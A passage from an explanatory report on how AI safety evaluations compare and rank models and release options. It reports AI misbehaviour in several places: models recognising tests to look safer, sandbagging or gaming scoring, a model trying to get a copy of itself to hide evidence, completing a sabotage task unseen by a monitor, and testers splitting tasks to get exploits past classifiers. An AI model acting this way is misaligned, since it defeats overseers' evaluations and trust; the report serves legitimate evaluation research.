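AISI's short hacking tasks also don't settle how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rank. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Running the same tasks more times would add little, because both models already score close to the maximum.

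### Models that recognise a test

Statistics can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. If model A misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate will be 2%. If model B misbehaves in 5% of real situations and never recognises a test, its measured rate will be 5%. The comparison would wrongly rank A as better behaved than B, and A would also fall below a fixed limit of 3%, which its real rate exceeds.

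Recognising a test can also raise a model's capability scores, if the model works out how the test awards points and aims for those. The model could instead sandbag, deliberately performing worse than it can.

The 2025 tests give only indirect evidence about whether models recognize tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes identified an attack in its private reasoning, for instance by calling a prompt an "injection attack". Recognizing an attack is useful in real life and is different from recognizing a test. But a model that has learned to spot the usual test attacks may look more secure than it would against new ones. Recognizing an attack also did not always prevent it from working. In one case, Opus 4 noted that a user was trying to trick it into revealing a password, decided not to reveal it, and then did so anyway.

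In its 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", though it did not estimate how much this changed the results. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. It argues that testers can't rule this out with a traditional evaluation before release and need deep access to the developer's internal systems. To compare models, testers would need that access at every company involved. If they compare two models but can read the private reasoning of only one, they may discover that it recognises tests and wrongly assume that the other doesn't.

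### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. The exercise covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, to let the tests run.

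Anthropic focused on harmful behaviour in difficult simulated situations. One Claude model played users and created the fictional settings in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns for each model and 250 longer ones. Another scored the results, usually without knowing which model it was judging. OpenAI used its own tests of jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, false statements and scheming (secretly working against what people want).

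| Area | Tester | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Help with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude Opus 4; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Excessive agreement with users | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some difficulty |
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
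| False statements | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Both companies reported results that favoured the other, which makes the findings more credible. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. However, in Anthropic's second set of automated tests, o3 had no advantage over the Claude models.

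Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison. Anthropic had built its main harness for Claude, and OpenAI's models had to use tools through plain text instead of their usual mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations.

In one test, this kind of handicap probably made OpenAI's models look safer, because a model that struggles with its tools is also worse at sabotage. The models had to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing, and the Claude models succeeded much more often. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their harness, which did not preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

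OpenAI found errors in its automatic grading. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 once the company took these errors into account.

The exercise was better at finding problems than at ranking models. If GPT-4.1 gives detailed help to a simulated terrorist, OpenAI has a problem to fix, regardless of how often Claude does the same. But the tests took place after the models were released, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the findings appeared. A similar exercise before release would require companies to share unreleased models with a competitor.

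### Later comparisons

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to an agreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, treated the negotiations as still under way in September. The proposed agreement would be legally binding and would let each company test the other's models without keeping the data. It would cover only commercially available models, so it would not help with decisions before release.

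Outside organisations can compare models from more companies at once. AISI tested open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This helps developers and governments judge what attackers can already download, which they need to know to set a competitor baseline.

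In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that on one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another benchmark gave attackers 15 attempts to mislead a model with hidden instructions. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight Nvidia model.

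Chance is unlikely to explain differences that large, though differences in harness still might. The ranking of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on cheating is much less certain. Repeated runs of the same 25 scenarios are not independent, and one or two scenarios where Claude happens to do badly could account for the whole gap. Combining all 17 benchmarks into one score would hide that uncertainty and require deciding how much each benchmark should count.

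## Turning test results into a ranking or a grade

An evaluation body that combines the test results of several models into one score, rank or grade for each has to decide how much each test counts and whether a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on another. Those decisions can change which model comes first, even if the test results stay the same. Nearly all the published examples concern models that were already public.

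### Averages

The simplest method is to average the scores. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis was an average of ten benchmarks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. An average is easy to check, but it only makes sense if a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. Tests with widely spread scores also affect the ranking more than their weights suggest. If every model scores between 95% and 98% on a biology test and between 20% and 80% on a coding test, the coding test will largely determine the ranking.

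Averages from different sets of tests aren't comparable. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index with 51 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 after a later change of method. The lower score doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker than GPT-5.2, because the tests had changed.

### Item response theory

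Item response theory estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. Psychologists developed it for exams, where students play the part of the models. In the simplest version, the chance that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal *e*<sup>*θ* − *δ*</sup>, where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty, so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. A program adjusts the abilities and difficulties until the predictions fit the actual successes and failures as closely as possible. Tasks that only the strongest models solve end up with high difficulty.

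Models that took different tests can be compared if other models took both tests. If model A scores 60% on an easy test and model B scores 50% on a hard one, the other models' results indicate how much harder B's test was. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method to put around 40 benchmarks on one scale, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

In the simplest version, models that all attempt the same equally weighted tasks rank exactly by how many they solve. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. The evaluator must therefore still choose which tests to include, as with an average. The method also assumes a single kind of ability, so a model that is excellent at biology and poor at hacking gets a middling estimate.

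AI benchmarks usually test far fewer models than exams test students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* The estimation tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes produced unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly distributed.

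### Pairwise comparisons

On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores like the Elo ratings of chess players. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the expected chance that the first one wins is:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*B* − *A*)/400</sup>)

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena with 1,503 points, against 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, according to The Next Web (2026). A 39-point lead means, by the formula, that Claude should win about 56% of their contests.

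The Next Web also puts the American lead at less than three percentage points, apparently because 39 is 2.7% of 1,464. That percentage is meaningless, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave the predicted win rates unchanged but reduce the 2.7% to 1.6%.

Votes also measure what users prefer, which can conflict with safety. Someone who asks for a working cyberattack will prefer the model that provides one.

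### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, released version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024. AILuminate sends a system thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts the answers that violate its safety standard. Four of its five grades depend on a reference system, which MLCommons built from small open-weight models. The last two columns show how the grading rules would work with two hypothetical reference systems.

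| Grade | Rule for violating answers | If the reference violates 4% of the time | If the reference violates 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Under half the reference's rate | Under 2% | Under 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 2% to 6% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate | 6% to 12% | 1.5% to 3% |
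| Poor | Over 3 times the reference's rate | Over 12% | Over 3% |

A system that gives violating answers 1.8% of the time would fall from Very Good to Fair if MLCommons adopted the safer reference, even though the system hadn't changed. Relative grades can keep pace with progress this way, but readers need to know which reference a grade uses. Excellent, unlike the relative grades, is a fixed standard. Because the grades count only violating answers, a system that refused every request would be graded Excellent, so a buyer would need a separate measure of usefulness.

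### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that was already available. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains and used item response theory to estimate an overall score. It calls this an Elo score, but the score is based on success on tasks, not on contests between models.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
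|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
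| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| **Overall score** | | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** | **749 ± 46** |

CAISI fixed its suite in advance, so it could not pick tests that made DeepSeek look bad. It kept PortBench private, and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used is not public either, although a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

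CAISI gave the five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. The single cyber test in the table therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests together.

On CAISI's scale, 200 points correspond to about three times the odds of solving a task. A model that gains 200 points goes from a 50% chance of solving a task to a 75% chance, because odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1. Another 200 points take it to 90%. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, which gives it about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

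#### From points to months

CAISI plotted models' overall scores against their release dates and drew separate trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), each model used for such lines had to score higher than every earlier model from its own country. The lines begin with OpenAI's o1, when leading models started to reason before answering.

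The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart, which is the time since American models reached the level Chinese models have reached now. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also describes the American frontier as roughly eight months ahead in general. It doesn't say whether the headline figure of "about 8 months" comes from the comparison with GPT-5, the trend lines or both.

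If GPT-5.5 represents the American frontier at that time, a 460-point gap over eight months means the frontier rose about 58 points a month. The 28-point margin around DeepSeek V4's score would then change the lag by only about half a month either way. A different choice of tests could change the lag much more, and the published margin doesn't include that uncertainty.

#### The price comparison

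CAISI also compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 with that of a similar American model. To choose that model, it removed every American model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The comparison counted only tasks that both models solved. It left out PortBench because CAISI's cost method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

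CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 is more cost-efficient than "other models of similar capability" depends on one competitor. CAISI's filter for choosing competitors may also have removed a suitable one, since a model that charges twice as much per token costs less to use if it needs a third as many tokens. The filter excluded GPT-5, the model CAISI considered closest to DeepSeek V4 in ability.

#### Which tests create the gap?

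Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large gap to three tests. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest with its statistical model. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Simple averages of the table's results support their point about how much these tests matter.

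| Tests included | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equal weight per test | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| All nine, equal weight per domain | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 |
| Without the three disputed tests | 91.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 |

Weighting by domain widens Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek V4 from about 5 points to 8. Without the disputed tests, DeepSeek V4 scores slightly higher.

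These differences don't prove that CAISI's suite was unfair. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the models, since all four score at least 90%. CAISI had committed to the suite beforehand, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out a mistake in how it ran the model. The estimated cyber score is harder to defend, because CAISI gives no separate margin of error for it and it is the only cyber result in the table.

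Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI's simple harness doesn't bring out what models can do in the software they were trained to use. Brand thinks the true gap between the best open models and the closed ones is smaller than Lambert does.

*How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models about 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which helps explain why estimates differ. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the private tests may measure different skills. CAISI's figure is close to the private-test estimate. Brand and Lambert contrast CAISI's figure with Epoch's index, which shows a gap of roughly 3 to 7 months since early 2025, but consider both measures incomplete. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at about 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'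 *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

#### Is the gap widening, steady or narrowing?

CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap was roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. The gap shrank on a third measure, the LiveBench benchmark. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model trailed by 15% on LiveBench early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

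This disagreement can be explained without political bias. Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of tasks and another solves 45%. If both improve by the same amount on an item response scale until the first solves 95%, the second will solve about 91%. The gap in ability is the same, but the gap in percentages has shrunk from 15 points to 4. Differences between the test suites also matter.

Two later changes make the dispute harder to settle. Artificial Analysis now uses item response theory for its own chart of progress by country, according to its *AI Trends*. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of the suite it used in July, when it found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Chinese models may have caught up somewhat since May, but the change of tests could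 also explain part of the difference.

The number of months matters politically. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead. By that argument, they could slow down by six months if their companies led by eight months, but not if they led by four.

### How a high average can hide a failure

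Suppose two models have these invented safety scores, where higher is safer:

| | Biology | Cyber | Deception | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 95 | 40 | 76.7 | 40 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75.0 | 75 |

Model A has the higher average, but it fails if the evaluation body requires a score of at least 50 in every area. An average lets excellent biology safeguards compensate for frequent deception, even though those safeguards don't protect the people the model deceives.

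*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 released models on nine dimensions of risk, including sandbagging, manipulation and hazardous knowledge, and ranked them by a plain average of their safety rates. Kimi K2 Thinking came first with 74.93%, although its safety rate on manipulation, 1.11%, was tied for the lowest. GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but scored 100% on one dimension, tying for first.

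Zhang and colleagues emphasise that no model was first on more than two dimensions, but this is true only if ties are excluded. GPT-4o was alone in first place on manipulation and on BeHonest, a test of honesty, and tied for first on two more.

The choice of dimensions also determined which model ranked first. If Zhang and colleagues had left out WMDP, their test of hazardous knowledge, GPT-4o would have ranked first and Kimi K2 Thinking fourth. In a separate ranking for more ordinary harmful content, they placed Kimi in the lowest of four tiers.

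All 14 models would have failed if they had been required to score at least 50% on every dimension, because none scored above 33.33% on manipulation. Readers could not tell this from the ranking alone.

### Removing the last-placed model can change the winner

Rankings can also give odd results when an evaluator uses only the order of the models on each test. Suppose three tests rank model A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. If a model gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last, B comes first with seven points to A's six, even though A beats B on three of the five tests.

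| | Points from three tests | Points from two tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Model C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An evaluator might rank three models on each of five tests, giving two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If the order is A, B, C on three tests and B, C, A on the other two, B wins with seven points to A's six and C's two. If the evaluator then removes C, first place is worth one point and second place none. A now wins by three points to two, although no result for A or B has changed. A company could exploit this by entering an extra model or withdrawing one.

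This reversal differs from a model losing places as better ones arrive. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' ranking within about two months. New models had overtaken it, and a ranking is supposed to show that.

#### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about combining voters' rankings of candidates. For AI evaluation, the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. With three or more models and at least two tests, no rule can always produce a complete overall order while meeting all of these conditions:

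- It works for any combination of test rankings.
- If every test puts A above B, the overall order does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two models.
- No single test always determines the overall order.

The points count breaks the third condition. Comparing models two at a time and choosing the one that wins on most tests meets that condition, but it can fail to produce a ranking. If one test ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two tests to one.

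Arrow's theorem doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. Many sets of results cause no conflict, and a model that is best on every test comes first under any reasonable rule. The theorem also doesn't apply to judging whether a single model meets a fixed standard.

Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out averaging test scores, because averages use the size of the scores as well as their order. Removing model C doesn't change the average of model A or model B. But the evaluator must justify treating a point on one test as equal to a point on another.

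An evaluator can lose this advantage by adjusting the scores relative to the other models. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* sets the best result of each era to 100, scales the others to match and averages them. With invented scores, scaling each test to its best result can also cause a reversal:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Scaled average without C | Scaled average with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
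| Model A | 40 | 80 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| Model B | 50 | 65 | 90.6 | 65.6 |
| Model C | 100 | 0 | | 50.0 |

Model C's high score makes test 1 count for less in the comparison of A and B, so A moves ahead of B. Scaling every test to a fixed maximum would avoid this.

### Profiles, floors, bands and margins of error

A profile gives a separate result for each risk. CAISI reported its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking this way, without an overall score. Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved 40.0% of the tasks on a hacking test, against GPT-5's 73.5%. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that viewing a gap as a single distance obscures this kind of difference. A profile avoids most of the problems of combining tests on different risks, but someone choosing a model must still weigh those risks against each other.

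Minimum scores, or floors, stop a good result on one risk from cancelling out a bad one on another. They are the most useful remedy for a release decision because they add the fixed standard of a single-system assessment to a comparison. But somebody has to justify each floor, which is as hard as setting any other threshold.

An acceptable model can also fail by chance when it has to meet many minimum scores. If it has a 5% chance of narrowly failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The evaluation body can reduce this risk by using larger samples or by retesting narrow failures under rules set in advance.

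Grading models in broad bands avoids ranking them on small differences that may be meaningless. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed 18 available models in green, yellow or red zones for separate risks. Green allows routine use, yellow calls for stronger protections and red means suspending development or release. None of the models reached red. For biological and chemical risks, the lab said only that it could not rule out yellow for most of the models, which is more honest than a precise rank. Two models with nearly identical scores can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so a band should come with the underlying score.

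With a margin of error, readers can see when a difference in rank may be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 is 51 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini in CAISI's scores. If the two errors were independent, the 95% interval for that lead would run from about −3 to 105, so the evidence isn't quite strong enough to say which model is more capable. Ranking them fourth and fifth would suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models that also estimate how hard each task is and where the variation in scores comes from.

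Such margins usually cover only the uncertainty within the chosen tests. To show how much the choice of tests matters, an evaluation body can recalculate the ranking with each test left out in turn and with several reasonable sets of weights. If a model's rank varies from first to fourth, as Kimi K2 Thinking's does depending on whether WMDP is included, the body should publish that range instead of a single rank.

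## Comparing ways of releasing the same model

A developer can release one model in several forms that carry very different risks. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, passes requests that look like hacking to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted users can reach it directly, so a single cyber score could not describe both versions.

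An evaluation body therefore has to assess a model together with its safeguards and the rules on who may use it. It can judge the developer's proposed release against a fixed standard, or compare it with other ways of releasing the same model. Most of the evidence below on the 2026 releases comes from pre-release tests that the developers ran or commissioned and then published themselves.

### The options and how far a developer can reverse them

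| Release option | Who gains access | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Only the researchers who develop and test the model | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own AI agents | Yes, but not any damage already done |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has vetted | Mostly: it can end their access, but they keep what the model produced |
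| Public service with safeguards | Anyone who signs up, including people who hide their intentions | Mostly: it can tighten safeguards, close accounts or shut the service, but users keep what the model produced |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough computing power to run the model | No |

A developer that starts with a narrow release keeps its other options open, including publishing the weights later. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in stages because of its dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, broader access followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. The model's developer, Z.AI, co-wrote the framework that praises this approach.

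Outsiders know least about internal use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that little is known about how they decide to do so. OpenAI has disclosed some of its rules for GPT-6 Astra. It says it encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, with access still narrow at first.

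### Testing before and after safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards estimates what someone could do with it after a successful jailbreak or a theft of its weights, while testing it with safeguards estimates what people can get from the service as the developer offers it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report both results, because together they help determine which release options are acceptable.

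| | With safeguards, reliably refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, often helps with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability without safeguards** | Probably safe as a service or as downloadable weights | May be safe to release, but later models will need stronger safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability without safeguards** | May be safe as a restricted service, but not as downloadable weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

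To illustrate the table, Bowen and colleagues tested four models that were already public. They estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75% on capability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models complied with 10–15%. If the capability limit is 60%, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, o1 might be acceptable as a service, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be acceptable even as downloadable weights. If the limit is 80%, all four might be acceptable in any form. The choice between release options still depends on a fixed threshold.

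Bowen and colleagues say the numbers are only illustrative. If a model complies with five of 39 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate is about 4% to 27%. A low compliance rate is also weak evidence that the safeguards would stop determined attackers, so they ask for a third kind of test, which measures how easily someone can get around the safeguards.

To compare a public service with downloadable weights, an evaluation body needs to test both the model's underlying ability and its refusals, because the service's safeguards may not survive in the downloadable version. One objection is that a safety case needs only one sound argument, either that the model can't help with a weapon or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers also need to plan for more capable models and for the failure of safeguards. The objection has some force when a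 developer has already settled on one form of release.

Testing without safeguards may require the developer to train a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse, which would be dangerous if stolen. That version also isn't always the most capable. On two of Astra's biology tests, it did better at predicting which coronaviruses could enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) but worse at predicting the function of altered proteins (0.35 against 0.40). Testers who want an upper estimate should run both versions and take the higher score.

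In 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely evaluated models both with and without safeguards, and that outside testers mostly saw the safeguarded version. Outside testers' access has improved in at least some cases. For example, the nonprofit SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of Astra and two safeguarded configurations before release.

### GPT-6 Astra: one model, several levels of access

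OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, in stages. On 3 September 2026 it gave access to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Users could also do different things with the model depending on who they were.

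| User | Access to Astra's cyber abilities |
|---|---|
| Small group of alpha testers | Advanced cybersecurity work from the start |
| Defenders with Daybreak Blue access | Advanced work at a later stage |
| Ordinary users | Defensive tasks such as secure code review, but no help with creating exploits |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | A wider range of refusals |

The third row comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and the others come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue access for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol removes the system-level guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests. An assessment of Astra's public service would therefore not cover Daybreak Blue.

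Readers can easily apply published test results to the wrong form of a model's release. OpenAI's exploit scores for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an ordinary user can get from the model. Its main jailbreak tests attack the model without the classifiers that protect the public service, so they probably understate how hard that service is to misuse. A reader who combined the two results would be judging a product that OpenAI doesn't offer to the public.

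OpenAI also warned that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some not directly related to cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the advanced features to help companies prevent attacks without empowering attackers, and that it sees sales for defensive use as a critical source of revenue. That gives the company a financial reason to estimate the benefits of partner access generously. *Path to Astra* doesn't set out the benefits and harms of each level of access side by side.

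### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: the same weights with different safeguards

Anthropic had used the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. In September, eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. Anthropic also created a third form of access through Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to any Enterprise plan customer. It only scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, so those customers benefit from the stronger model without being able to give it arbitrary instructions.

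According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards use a probe that reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second model examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a conversation is blocked.

Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. In one test, with some of Firefox's normal protections absent, the model turned known flaws in the browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no separate capability scores for Fable 5.1 because the model's classifiers consistently intervened in these tests, so it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

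That conclusion holds if the classifiers also recognise disguised requests. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the classifiers. It found no universal jailbreak and never obtained a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten cases its testers split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, and in four of those they got a working exploit by using a weaker model for the critical steps.

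Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Testers could check this by giving a weaker model the same tasks with and without Fable 5.1's contributions. If it succeeded more often with them, the public version would add some risk in the way GovAI warns that combinations of models can. Of two other outside teams, 10a Labs obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon, and Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on only two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

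Anthropic also looked at how much legitimate work its safeguards block. Fable 5.1 interrupts defensive coding less often than Fable 5 did. It still does so more often than Opus 5, because the company wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. An evaluation body would need such figures to compare the benefits of different ways of releasing a model, since a service that blocks most defensive work is much less useful.

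### The best option and the best permitted option

The figures in this example are invented. They give the benefit and harm of four release options relative to no release, all in the same unit.

| Release option | Benefit | Harm | Net value | Harm of 1 or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Public service | 5 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Selected partners | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
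| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The public service has the highest net value. But if the evaluation body limits harm to 1, release to selected partners becomes the best permitted option, and society gives up 1.5 in net value in return for less harm.

Comparing release options by net value ignores who bears the harm. A benefit to a software company cancels out an equal harm to a hospital's patients, even though the patients may gain nothing from the release. A limit on harm protects the patients even when others would gain more than they lose. But it can also rule out an option that exceeds it only slightly, however large the benefit.

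The best choice can also depend on whether a release can be reversed. Suppose the harm from downloadable weights is equally likely to be 2 or 8, which gives the average of 5 in the table. Publishing the weights immediately has an expected net value of 1. If the developer starts with a public service and soon learns which figure is correct, it can publish the weights if the harm is 2, for a net value of 4, or keep the service if the harm is 8, for a net value of 3. The expected net value is then 3.5, higher than for either the weights or the service alone. This calculation leaves out any harm limit and assumes that public use reveals how people would misuse the weights, which it may not.

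### What environmental review requires

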